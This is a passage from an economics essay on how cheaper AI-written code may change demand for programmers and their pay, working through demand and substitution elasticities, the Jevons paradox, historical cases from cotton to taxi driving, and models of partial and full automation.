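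Leaving the checking to AI can also go wrong. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how the internet company Cloudflare had agents rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, while other agents reviewed each change and answered the reviews. The version Cloudflare published could not at first run the framework's own default application, and it reportedly had many security holes. The agents had listed the framework's features and copied the tests that matched them, so they missed tests for rare cases, including one that checked whether a security step failed safely. The reviewing agents could only judge the code against the tests and instructions they had. Someone who knew Next.js deeply might have noticed what was missing, which is roughly Willison's point.

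Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest that the tools are moving into later stages. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%. If they had only sped up the writing of code, the model fitted to autocomplete would predict 58% more files, 32% more commits and 9% more releases from that rise. Demirer and colleagues measured 187%, 109% and 20%. The rise in releases is still small, but it is more than twice the prediction, which means that σ = 0.25 describes a tool that helps with one stage, and that the 26% ceiling doesn't apply to a tool that helps with several. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to be able to deal with the bottlenecks.

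AI tools may lead to more finished software over time, even without better models. Economists have long noticed that computers benefited firms only after the firms had reorganised around them. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same with industrial AI in American manufacturing, using census data for 2017 and 2021. Productivity and profits fell at first and rose later, with the early losses mostly at older businesses. At the company with the doubling target, throughput hardly changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022 and too small to be sure of in older ones.

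A delay of this kind would explain some of the missing output, and Chen and Stratton could not have seen it end because their data stop in March 2026. But the delay can't explain all of the missing output, because reorganising moves people to the slow stage, as in the team of four, and that stage still limits how fast software gets finished. The company that did reorganise sped up by having people read less, and nobody yet knows what problems that will cause in a few years.

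It is also possible that the finished software exists and the researchers didn't count it. The GitHub figures cover only public projects. From internal Microsoft data, Demirer and colleagues calculate that their method picked up about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. They also can't see the software that companies build for their own use. Chen and Stratton's data on firms fill much of that gap, because teams close tickets for internal tools as they do for public ones, and the pass-through there was also low. Neither dataset contains the small programs that people build for a single afternoon's use, of which there are probably a great many now. METR's survey suggests that these programs add some value, though less than the time once needed to write them would suggest, and no one seems to have measured the total.

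None of this evidence covers the models released since the spring of 2026. Later tools could do well at review, or at finding out what customers want. By the simple formula, if AI took over stages that fill 90% of the working time, a programmer could work up to ten times as fast, and at 99%, up to a hundred times as fast. Some stage would still need a person, so the employer would still need programmers, though perhaps very few for the same amount of software.

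## How cheaper code changes the demand for programmers and their pay

As long as some stage of software work needs a person, the number of people employed depends partly on how much software gets made. When code gets cheaper, each program takes fewer hours of a programmer's time, but customers order more programs because they cost less.

### The two effects in one formula

Let c be the cost of making one program, including wages and AI. If competition keeps prices close to cost, the number of programs that customers buy is proportional to c^(−η), where η is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At η = 1, a fall in cost raises sales just enough to keep total spending on software the same.

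The programmer hours in each program vary as (c/w)^σ. If AI gets cheaper while pay stays the same, an hour of a programmer's time becomes expensive relative to the whole program, and employers shift work to AI. How far they can shift it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Multiplying hours per program by the number of programs gives the demand for programmers:

c^(−η) × (c/w)^σ = c^(σ−η) · w^(−σ)

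So at a given wage, cheaper software creates programming jobs only if η is greater than σ. In the general textbook formula, given in *Notes on Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2017), when another input gets 1% cheaper, demand for labour changes by (1 − s)(η − σ)%, where s is labour's share of the cost.

A 30% fall in c has these effects at unchanged pay:

| σ | η | Programmer hours per program | Programs bought | Programmer jobs |
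|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −9% | +43% | +31% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −9% | +4% | −5% |
| 3 | 1 | −66% | +43% | −51% |

Demirer and colleagues fitted the value of 0.25 to the output of developers using autocomplete. At that value, even a weak response from buyers is nearly enough to keep the number of jobs level. At σ = 3, buyers would have to respond three times as strongly as in the last row to do the same.

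Premise 3, that an employer who can trust the output needs no programmer, amounts to assuming a very high σ. At σ = 10 and η = 1, the same 30% fall in cost would remove 96% of the jobs. But reliable code doesn't by itself make σ high, because employers may still need people for the other stages of the work.

### When the tool replaces hours that programmers used to work

The 31% gain in the first row applies only if the input that gets cheaper is something employers were already paying for separately, such as an AI subscription. When a firm first moves from hand-written code to AI, the input that gets cheaper is instead the programmers' own work.

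The ten-hour job from the last section includes three hours of coding. If a tool does that coding for free, the job's cost and hours both fall by 30%. At η = 1, customers buy 43% more programs, each needing seven hours, so total hours return to their original level. Programmers spend 43% more time specifying and checking, which only makes up for the lost coding.

If programmers' time was once the whole cost of software, customers' total spending was also programmers' total pay. When η, the price elasticity of demand for software, equals 1, cheaper software leaves that spending unchanged, and some of it now goes to the AI company. Programmers' total pay can therefore grow only if η is above 1. Once AI is an established part of the cost, further falls in its price help programmers whenever η exceeds σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and programmers. That condition is much easier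 to meet if σ is still low by then.

### What the Jevons paradox requires

Optimists about programming jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient steam engines would lead people to burn more coal, because they would find more uses for steam power. In *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, Newport explains how people apply this to programmers: if one programmer can do the work of five, companies might fire four in five, or software might become so cheap that companies need more programmers than before.

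The number of programming jobs can fall or rise, depending on η. If the cost and the hours per program both fall by 80%, the number of jobs falls by 55% if η is 0.5, stays the same if η is 1, and more than doubles if η is 1.5. O'Reilly's example, in which productivity grows tenfold and the opportunities for software twentyfold, implies an η of about 1.3.

Willison (2024), in *Jevons paradox*, thought that cheaper code might greatly increase demand for custom software, making it easier for employers to justify hiring engineers. That is possible, but only if demand is highly sensitive to price (a high η). *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* makes the argument better because it covers both elasticities. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly sensitive to price and that AI is a poor substitute for engineers. They cite examples such as the roughly hundred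 million lines of code in a modern car, and argue that if there is a ceiling on demand for software, it is far off. However, computers also became vastly cheaper and more powerful during the decades in which software grew, so this history can't show how much of the growth came from cheaper programming.

Beck asks whether the substitution effect and the Jevons effect can both be right. They can, since the formula includes both, and the number of jobs depends on which is larger. He also raises a problem that the formula leaves out. If programs will be cheaper next year, customers have a reason to wait, and if enough of them do, falling costs bring little new demand for a while. Beck answers that trying an idea now costs so little that people won't bother to wait. This is plausible for small programs but less so for a company deciding whether to replace its accounting system.

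Beck compares programming with publishing, which became almost free after 1995 and produced an explosion of mostly terrible content. The comparison supports the claim that output will grow, but it gives programmers little reassurance about pay, because people can publish far more without anyone paying writers more.

Schmidt (2026) sorts the Jevons claims into those of optimists, "reshufflers" and sceptics. Mike Grouchy, one of the optimists, describes demand for software as "closer to infinite than fixed". But people may want more software without being willing to pay a programmer's wage for it, and η measures only what they buy. Grouchy worries that organisations will end up with more software than they can safely run and maintain. That would create work for programmers if organisations paid for the upkeep.

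### Why pay can fall while output rises

In a competitive market, an employer keeps hiring programmers until the last one's work is worth only as much as they cost. Pay therefore tends towards the value of the marginal product, which is the output added by the last hour of work multiplied by the value of each unit of that output. A coding tool raises the output added, but it can lower the value of each unit by a larger proportion.

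Suppose a firm has eight possible tasks for the week, worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000, $4,000, $2,500, $2,000, $1,500 and $1,000. Each of its four programmers can finish one task a week by hand or two with an AI coding tool. The firm does the most valuable tasks first.

| | Value added by hand | Value added with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First programmer | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Second programmer | $8,000 | $10,000 |
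| Third programmer | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Fourth programmer | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Whole team | $28,000 | $35,000 |

Output doubles and its value rises by a quarter, but the fourth programmer now adds less than before. If programmers cost $3,000 a week, the firm does best with three. If four identical programmers compete for these jobs, the most the firm would pay each of them while keeping all four falls from $4,000 to $2,500. That maximum falls because the work left for the fourth programmer is less valuable, even though no new programmers have entered the market and the tool hasn't replaced anyone directly.

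This is most likely in the short run, because a firm's list of projects reflects what it could afford when it drew up the list. Over a year or two, managers think of uses that once cost too much to consider, and new firms start up with their own ideas. If four more tasks worth $3,500 each turned up, the fourth programmer would add $7,000 a week and the firm would want to hire a fifth. η is therefore probably higher in the long run, and a fall in hiring soon after a new tool arrives isn't good evidence of a permanent loss.

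Demand can catch up in the long run only if the tools stop improving, or at least improve more slowly than firms find new projects. If the cost of code keeps falling every few months, firms may spend years working through tasks of lower and lower value. People in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work, which suggests that some are already doing this. However, the survey measured all of their work, and pay depends on the value of the last hour.

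### More people who can make software

Coding tools also change how many people can do the work, because someone who couldn't write a program before may now be able to get one written. In *Jevons Inversion*, Jayatillake expects more software engineers than ever, most of whom won't think of themselves as engineers. In his view, the developers who build similar applications at one company after another will lose out. Specialists in compilers, databases and security will still be needed, but there are fewer of them than there are software engineers today.

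Suppose employers want 131 programmers at the old pay for every 100 they employed before, as in the first row of the earlier table, but the tools have raised the number of people able to do the job to 150. Pay has to fall until employers want all 150. By Angrist's formula, a 1% fall in pay raises the demand for labour by (1 − s)σ + sη percent. If programmers' pay is half the cost of software (s = 0.5), with σ = 0.25 and η = 1, that is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.625%. Pay then has to fall by about 20%. This is roughly what happened in the imaginary region at the start, where jobs rose by half and hourly pay fell from $50 to $40.

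In this example σ stays at 0.25, so the tools are no better at replacing programmers than they were in the most favourable case. Pay falls only because more people can do the work. Programmers' pay could therefore fall even after models stopped improving, because newcomers would go on learning to use the existing tools for years. Premise 4 doesn't account for this, since it includes better models as the only threat to the value of programmers' work.

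It is uncertain how many newcomers can do a programmer's job. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. An account may belong to a student, a hobbyist or nobody active, so this growth is better evidence of interest than of competition for jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to bet that people without engineering skills will not take over much of the work, because they think a lack of skilled judgement, rather than trouble with syntax, kept such people out in the past. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* lends them some support, since some of its participants missed serious faults in their programs. But newcomers don't need to match a professional engineer to lower pay for simple work, such as building a small website whose owner can see whether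 it works.

### Which skills become scarcer

Whether newcomers can enter a job depends on which parts of it a tool takes over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two office jobs that computers changed at around the same time. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their work, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept mainly counting and shelving.

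| 1980 to 2018, US | Jobs | Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Their explanation is that everyone in a job has to be able to do all of its tasks. Automating the hardest task lets in people who couldn't do it, and pay falls as they arrive. Automating the easy tasks leaves only hard ones, so fewer people qualify, and the people who still qualify earn more.

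In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson studied how pay and employment changed in 303 US occupations as the expertise they required changed. They measured the expertise in a task by how rare and specialised the words describing it were, then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations where the remaining work had become more expert, and the reverse happened where it had become less expert. A rise of one standard deviation in required expertise was associated with 18% higher pay.

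They also acknowledge another explanation for why accounting clerks lost jobs. Their model assumes that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output is above 1. If it isn't, the jobs may have disappeared because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. The same could be true of programming, in which case a smaller and better-paid profession wouldn't show that expertise had become scarce.

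In a more recent example, satellite navigation automated taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this lowered wages but led to many more drivers. According to MIT lecture slides (2026), the number of US taxi drivers rose 209% between 2000 and 2018. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber also grew in those years and brought in both passengers and drivers, so navigation can't account for the whole increase.

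Tom MacWright's fear that programming will become an unskilled trade resembles the case of the inventory clerks, and Beck's forecast that value will move to judging what to build resembles that of the accounting clerks. Which case applies depends on the programmer. Autor and Thompson suggest that basic coding may be a simple task for a senior engineer and a specialised skill for a junior one, so the same tool could raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior's. The premium for writing code by hand falls in either case. The premium for directing agents and checking their work can rise only while that work remains necessary and hard to learn.

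The effect of automation on an occupation may change over time. Amazon's inventory systems first took the thinking out of warehouse work, and Autor and Thompson expect its robots to take over the simpler physical tasks. The remaining jobs would then be fewer, more technical and better paid. Programmers could go through these changes in the opposite order, because tools that write routine code make an experienced engineer's remaining work more expert, while tools that also design software and review code would take over the expert part.

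### How buyers have responded so far

These effects depend heavily on η, which nobody seems to have measured well for software. Silicon Canals points out that economists can use supermarket scanner data to see exactly how a price cut on canned tomatoes affects sales, but have nothing comparable for white-collar work, including software engineering. The Argument reports that the economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. Without such data, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) took its figure for how readily users switch between software packages, about 1.5, from a 2005 study of video games and consoles. Because that figure measures switching, it isn't an estimate of how much more software people buy when the price falls.

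The most direct evidence comes from app stores, and it is discouraging for optimists, because new apps multiplied without any rise in total use. Demirer and colleagues considered three ways the extra apps could still have benefited people, and the evidence fits none of them. Total use would have risen if a few of the apps had been big hits, or if many had each found a small audience. If people had switched to apps that suited them better, more of the new apps would have found users, but the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads after three months rose from about 18% to 31% during 2025.

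This suggests that attention limits demand for consumer apps, but it is weak evidence about η elsewhere. Many apps were already free, so cheaper code couldn't lower their price. App stores also leave out software that businesses commission or build for themselves, where a lower cost could matter much more.

Malo and colleagues looked for changes in what businesses buy. They describe a choice between buying a product and building the few functions a customer uses. Buying means paying the vendor, fitting the product into other systems and accepting some dependence on the vendor. Building means paying for the first version and then for checking, hosting, repairs and occasional failures. AI agents have clearly cut the cost of the first version, but it is less clear how much they have cut the later costs.

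The Craft suite is a set of open-source programs meant to compete with products such as Photoshop and Word. Its creators and their AI agents produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but the typical application is only 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own plans.

Some businesses already build software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed. Among developers who build software in-house, 77% write small scripts and 63% make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. So most in-house software seems to add to what companies buy, as the optimists' argument requires.

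US national accounts show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of business investment in software in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the accounts value in-house software by developers' pay, so they would miss an increase in how much the same staff build. The data also end before the strongest coding agents arrived.

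When customers replace a vendor's product with their own versions, the amount of programming doesn't necessarily fall. A vendor with ten programmers uses about 20,000 hours of their time a year. If 1,000 customers each built their own version and spent 30 hours a year on it, they would use 30,000 hours. But many of those hours might come from accountants or office managers instead of programmers, and the vendor's programmers would still lose their jobs.

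The formula assumes that sellers pass savings on to buyers. A vendor facing little competition can instead keep its prices up, cut its programmers' hours and keep the savings as profit, in which case demand doesn't grow. But customers who could credibly build their own tools can push prices down without leaving, and Malo and colleagues expect this to happen before vendors lose many sales.

Demand for small jobs may be weakening on freelance marketplaces. In the latest reported quarter, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier and its marketplace revenue was down 15.5%, while spending per buyer rose. Fiverr's management attributed part of the decline to AI, mainly in work that is easy to automate. Upwork's active clients fell by 4.1%. Both sites sell many services besides programming, so these figures are only tentative evidence of weaker demand for programmers.

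### Cotton, steel and cars

The best evidence on how η changes over time comes from manufacturing. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied US cotton, steel and car production, with cotton records going back to the early nineteenth century. In each industry, machines let workers produce far more, and employment grew for decades before it shrank. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more workers.

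Bessen's explanation begins with the different uses people have for cloth. The first set of clothes is worth a lot to its owner, and curtains are worth less. When cloth is expensive, many people can't afford even the valuable uses, so a price cut brings in a lot of new demand. When cloth is cheap, people already have nearly all they want. His rough estimates of η fell enormously in all three industries:

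| Industry | Early η | Late η |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

In Bessen's model, each fall in cost comes from an equal percentage fall in hours per unit of output, so jobs grow if η, the elasticity of demand, is above 1. A 30% fall in cost would have raised employment by about 50% at cotton's early η and cut it by about 30% at its late η. Broadwoven textile mills employed more than 300,000 US production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

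The effect on programmers depends on where software is on this path. Consumer apps look close to saturation. Business software probably has further to go, because many small firms still run on spreadsheets and have never been able to afford custom software. If that is right, cheaper code could increase programming jobs overall for some years, even while it reduces them in consumer app development.

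Amodei worries that AI is advancing too fast for demand to keep up, while Bessen notes that faster progress creates jobs faster where η is high. Both could be right at different times, because rapid progress would also use up the unmet demand sooner. Cotton took well over a century to go from one end of the path to the other, and at that pace a programmer could work a whole career without noticing the change. Software could get there within a single career if its cost keeps falling as quickly as it has in the past two years.

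Bessen limits his forecast to ten or twenty years from 2019 because markets may saturate by then and AI may come to replace whole occupations. Once a machine does everything in a job, more demand for the product no longer creates more demand for the people who used to make it. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely through automation.

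## Whether pay can hold once models can do the whole job

The second horn of the dilemma supposes that models will replace programmers as machines replaced elevator operators, handling every stage from specifying to maintaining software as well as a person can. Models can't do this yet. According to *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Premise 4 concerns what happens to pay if models reach that point.

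### The ceiling on pay

Where AI does a programmer's work equally well, the programmer's pay can't stay above the cost of having AI do it. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, and an AI system can do an hour's worth of the same work for $40. An employer who keeps the programmer at the old rate spends an extra $60 an hour, and competitors who switch can charge customers less. The programmer has to accept about $40 an hour or lose the work.

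Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. If AI could do an hour of programming for $100 today, at that rate the same work would cost about $7.70 after one year and $0.60 after two.

The price of a whole job probably falls more slowly than that. Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, none of them in coding, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The fall also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which includes software engineering, estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. At those rates the $100 hour would still cost between $1 and $4 after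 two years.

A benchmark question is also much simpler than a job, because it comes with a complete specification and a known answer. A model that scores 75% still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and an employer has to pay for failed attempts and for somebody to find them. Suppose $80 of the $100 goes to the AI and $20 to a person who checks its work. If the AI's price falls 13-fold each year, its part costs about 50 cents after two years, but the whole job still costs more than $20. The ceiling doesn't apply to the person checking until AI can do the checking too.

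The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may have paid for part of the fall in prices. But if the cost falls 13-fold a year, even a doubling of prices would delay the fall by only about three months.

For some work, the ceiling on pay is already far below what programmers earn. If the three engineers who could have rewritten Bun in a year had each cost $200,000, the AI use, at list prices, cost a little over a quarter of their combined $600,000. Sumner still had to supervise the rewrite.

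### Why pay can rise before it falls

Automating some parts of a job can make a person's time on the rest more valuable, so programmers don't move steadily towards the ceiling as models improve.

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models this with O-ring production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the product is the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works. Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker has a fixed amount of time and divides it among the tasks that haven't been automated.

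In a simple example, a job has five stages and the programmer has ten hours for it. The quality of each stage is proportional to the time spent on it, with two hours giving a quality of 1. Machines do any stage at a quality of 1.

| Stages done by machines | Hours for each remaining stage | Quality of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |

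The firm would automate only three stages, because the programmer now does each of the last two better than the machine. For the firm to automate the fourth stage, the machine has to reach a quality of 1.25 there. For the last, it has to reach 5, the quality a programmer achieves with all ten hours. The product is then equally good without the programmer, whose pay falls to what the machine costs.

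The numbers exaggerate the gain, since nobody reviews code five times as well by spending five times as long on it. But the example still shows that the second horn of the dilemma is harder to reach than it looks. A model that matches a busy programmer at each stage still can't replace one who has handed over most of the stages and has more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that indices which count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people AI displaces.

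Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, low enough for the weak links to cap total output. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does, total output would rise by less than 1% at that elasticity and by about 2% at 0.5.

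Jones and Tonetti then compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which a few tasks always need people. In the first, owners of machines end up with all the income. In the second, people do, because machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks are scarce. If 5% of tasks always needed people and machines did the rest with infinite productivity, output would be about 3.6 times as high. The two futures are hard to tell apart beforehand, because growth in the model is almost the same in both for the next 75 years if machines improve at the pace of the past 70. They rely partly on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task in the past, so the dates are rough. The model gives the share of income that goes to labour as a whole, not to any one occupation.

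Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that pay can collapse even before machines can do everything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do moves steadily up the ranking. People can do any task, and a machine does a task it has mastered exactly as well as a person. In one of their examples, the economy has ten machines for each worker, and the tasks are very poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.2). Their formula gives these levels of pay:

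| Share of tasks that machines can do | Pay (1 = no automation) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.5 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

At first, automation frees people to concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Beyond 82% of tasks, further automation spreads the same ten machines over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer, until human work is no longer scarce. At 91%, some people return to automated tasks alongside the machines and earn what a machine earns, although 9% of tasks still need a person.

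More machines delay the drop. With a hundred machines for each worker, pay would reach the bottom when 99% of tasks are automated instead of 91%, so Korinek and Suh describe pay as the result of a race between automation and investment. They simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year but never finish, and pay rises indefinitely. In the second and third, machines finish within 20 years and within 5, and pay collapses. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and pay collapses and then recovers as investment catches up.

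*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gets a less dramatic result from a model in which machines improve as they gather data. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the gain from better machines and the loss from crowding eventually cancel out, and pay stagnates. If they are close enough substitutes, automation can stop short of the last tasks, and pay keeps growing. This suggests that the assumed ease of substitution, which nobody can measure well, affects the outcome as much as the assumptions about AI do.

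Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. AI then takes over all "bottleneck" work, the work that growth depends on. A worker earns the value of the computing power that AI would need to do the same work. Pay stays above zero, but it stops growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

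How pay reaches the ceiling depends on what kept AI from doing the work. If computing power was too expensive, firms hand over the last task only once AI is as cheap as the worker, and pay reaches the ceiling without a jump. If AI couldn't do the task at any price, the worker earned extra for being the only one who could, and loses that extra as soon as a model can do it too. Programming looks closer to the second case. Where agents can do a coding job, they already tend to cost much less than a programmer, so ability is probably the main obstacle. Programmers will therefore probably get little warning from their pay, which could be at its highest just before it drops.

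### Whether scarce computing power leaves work for people

The ceiling on pay depends on three assumptions: that employers can get all the AI they want at its current price, that they don't care whether a person did the work, and that the work itself stays the same. If any of them is false, pay might hold even if models don't plateau.

Economists who doubt the first assumption often appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why countries trade. A country that is better at making everything still gains by importing some goods, because time spent making one product can't be spent making another. Likewise, AI could be better than people at every task and still leave some tasks to people, because computing power is limited. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* through a common comparison of people with ants.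 Even a far superior AI might trade with people, the ants in this comparison, if its own time had better uses.

Suppose that replacing an hour of programming takes computing power that a drug company would rent for $60. Nobody will rent out that computing power for less to write software, so a programmer can charge up to $60 an hour. If next year's models need only a thirteenth of the computing power for the same work, that limit falls to about $4.60 at the same rent. It stays at $60 only if the rent for computing power rises 13-fold in the same year.

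The prices that Roodman and Bye tracked fell even though chips are scarce. They were market prices, so they already included whatever extra customers pay because of the scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, though demand for chips still exceeds supply. It reported in an October headline that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers.

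Restrepo also objects that if people alone did some essential work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold the economy back more every year. Directing some computing power to it would eventually be worthwhile, even if AI had a greater advantage elsewhere. People would be left with "supplementary" work, which the economy can do without as it grows. His examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support. Pay for such work would also stay below the ceiling, because otherwise the work would be worth automating.

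Comparative advantage can also fail within a single job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study AI that runs several neighbouring steps without a break in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Suppose a programmer could do the third of five steps 5 minutes faster than an agent but would need 15 minutes to read what the agent had done so far. The firm does better to let the agent do all five steps.

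Scarce computing power can guarantee that people have useful work, but not that the work is programming or that it pays well. It protects programmers' pay only if the rental price of computing power rises at least as fast as the amount needed for each job falls.

### Keeping a person accountable

In Narayanan and Kapoor's decide-execute-deliver account, somebody has to answer for the software, and better models might not remove that barrier. If customers or courts insist that this be a person, AI can't do the whole job, however good its code is. The cost ceiling on pay then doesn't apply, because the person is part of what the customer is buying.

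Korinek and Suh study the related case of "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society chooses to keep for people even when machines could do them. In their model, enough such jobs can keep labour scarce and pay rising even when full automation is technically possible. They also find that slowing automation could raise pay considerably, but with a growing loss of output.

A preference for human workers is less likely to protect programmers than priests. People may also want a human judge, but few users know or care who wrote their calendar app. Restrepo doubts that this preference will protect even therapists and doctors, because enough computing power might make an AI so much better that patients stopped insisting on a person. Accountability is a more durable reason to keep people, since a court can fine a company or jail its director and can't do either to a model. But the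 law can hold a company responsible without requiring it to employ programmers. The company could buy insurance and have a manager sign for the software.

If programmers keep their jobs because a person must answer for the software, there could be few such jobs, since one person can answer for a lot of it. Suppose 100 programmers each answer for their own code. If agents write the code and each person can answer for what 20 programmers used to produce, the same amount of software needs only 5 people, and employing all 100 would take twenty times as much software. Their pay would depend on how much they had to know. If they only had to sign a form, many people could do the job and it would pay little, but if the law required a qualified engineer to examine the system, as it does for bridges in many places, the few people with that qualification could earn a lot.

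This could protect some pay indefinitely, but only if the duty falls to someone with a programmer's skills, takes much of their time, and is hard to avoid by buying software abroad or building it in-house. StrongDM already lets its agents ship code that nobody has read, so companies are unlikely to keep such a rule voluntarily. The best prospects are probably in aircraft, medical devices and payments, where regulators are already involved and a failure costs far more than a programmer.

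### Whether new work can appear faster than AI learns it

Automation has always come with new kinds of work, and a programmer's job today includes many tasks that nobody did in 1990. If new tasks keep appearing, people can stay busy even as AI improves without limit.

Suppose that each year AI takes over a fraction a of the tasks people do, and n new tasks appear. The number of tasks left to people settles at n/a. With 10 new tasks a year and a quarter of the existing ones lost, people keep 40 tasks, so they still have work while AI keeps advancing. If AI speeds up and takes half each year, people keep 20. A task then lasts two years on average, so someone who needs a year to learn it has only about a year left to earn from it.

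Korinek and Suh give a reason to expect the fraction to rise. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a fact or judging whether an answer is good enough, and suppose that new jobs only recombine them. Writing prompts for AI models was a new job, but people had long been deciding what they wanted, writing it down, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If AI can already do the small tasks, it can do a new job made of them from the start, so new jobs help workers only if they contain small tasks that AI still can't do.

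On this view, the outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is, machines eventually pass it and pay collapses. If there isn't, pay can rise for ever, but only if enough of the work is very difficult. Otherwise, pay collapses even though there are always some tasks machines can't do.

Jones and Tonetti doubt that new tasks would raise output. When every task is essential, each new one is another possible weak link. They treat most apparently new tasks as new ways of doing old ones, as when farmers went from digging by hand to ploughing with an ox and then to using satellite-guided tractors. Their model doesn't rule out new products that people want for their own sake, which they suggest as a topic for later research. New work can protect pay without a plateau, but not once AI learns the new tasks as quickly as people do.

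### What this means for premise 4

As long as an essential stage of software work still needs a programmer, pay can hold up without a plateau in model progress. Improvements at the other stages tend to make the remaining one more valuable. Pay may still fall if customers want little more software or if newcomers learn to do the remaining stage, but a plateau would not prevent either, as the example of the 150 programmers showed.

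Premise 4 also requires a much broader halt than programmers need. In the future Jones and Tonetti call incomplete automation, machines become infinitely productive at nearly everything, yet workers end up with all the income because a few tasks are never automated. For programmers, it would be enough if models never learned to find out what a customer wants, or never did it as well as an expert with all day to spend on it. The halt needn't be permanent either, since a programmer who retires in ten years needs people to keep doing that work only until then.

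Once models can do every stage as well as the best programmers, the argument behind premise 4 is mostly right. Pay for the same work falls to the cost of AI. Of the three defences, only accountability could keep pay well above that cost for long, and probably only for a small number of people. A plateau in AI progress can protect pay only if it comes before this point, in at least one essential stage of the work. After that, models can keep getting cheaper even if they gain no new abilities.

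A collapse in programming pay would not necessarily leave programmers without work. Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more than they do outside. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, its workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

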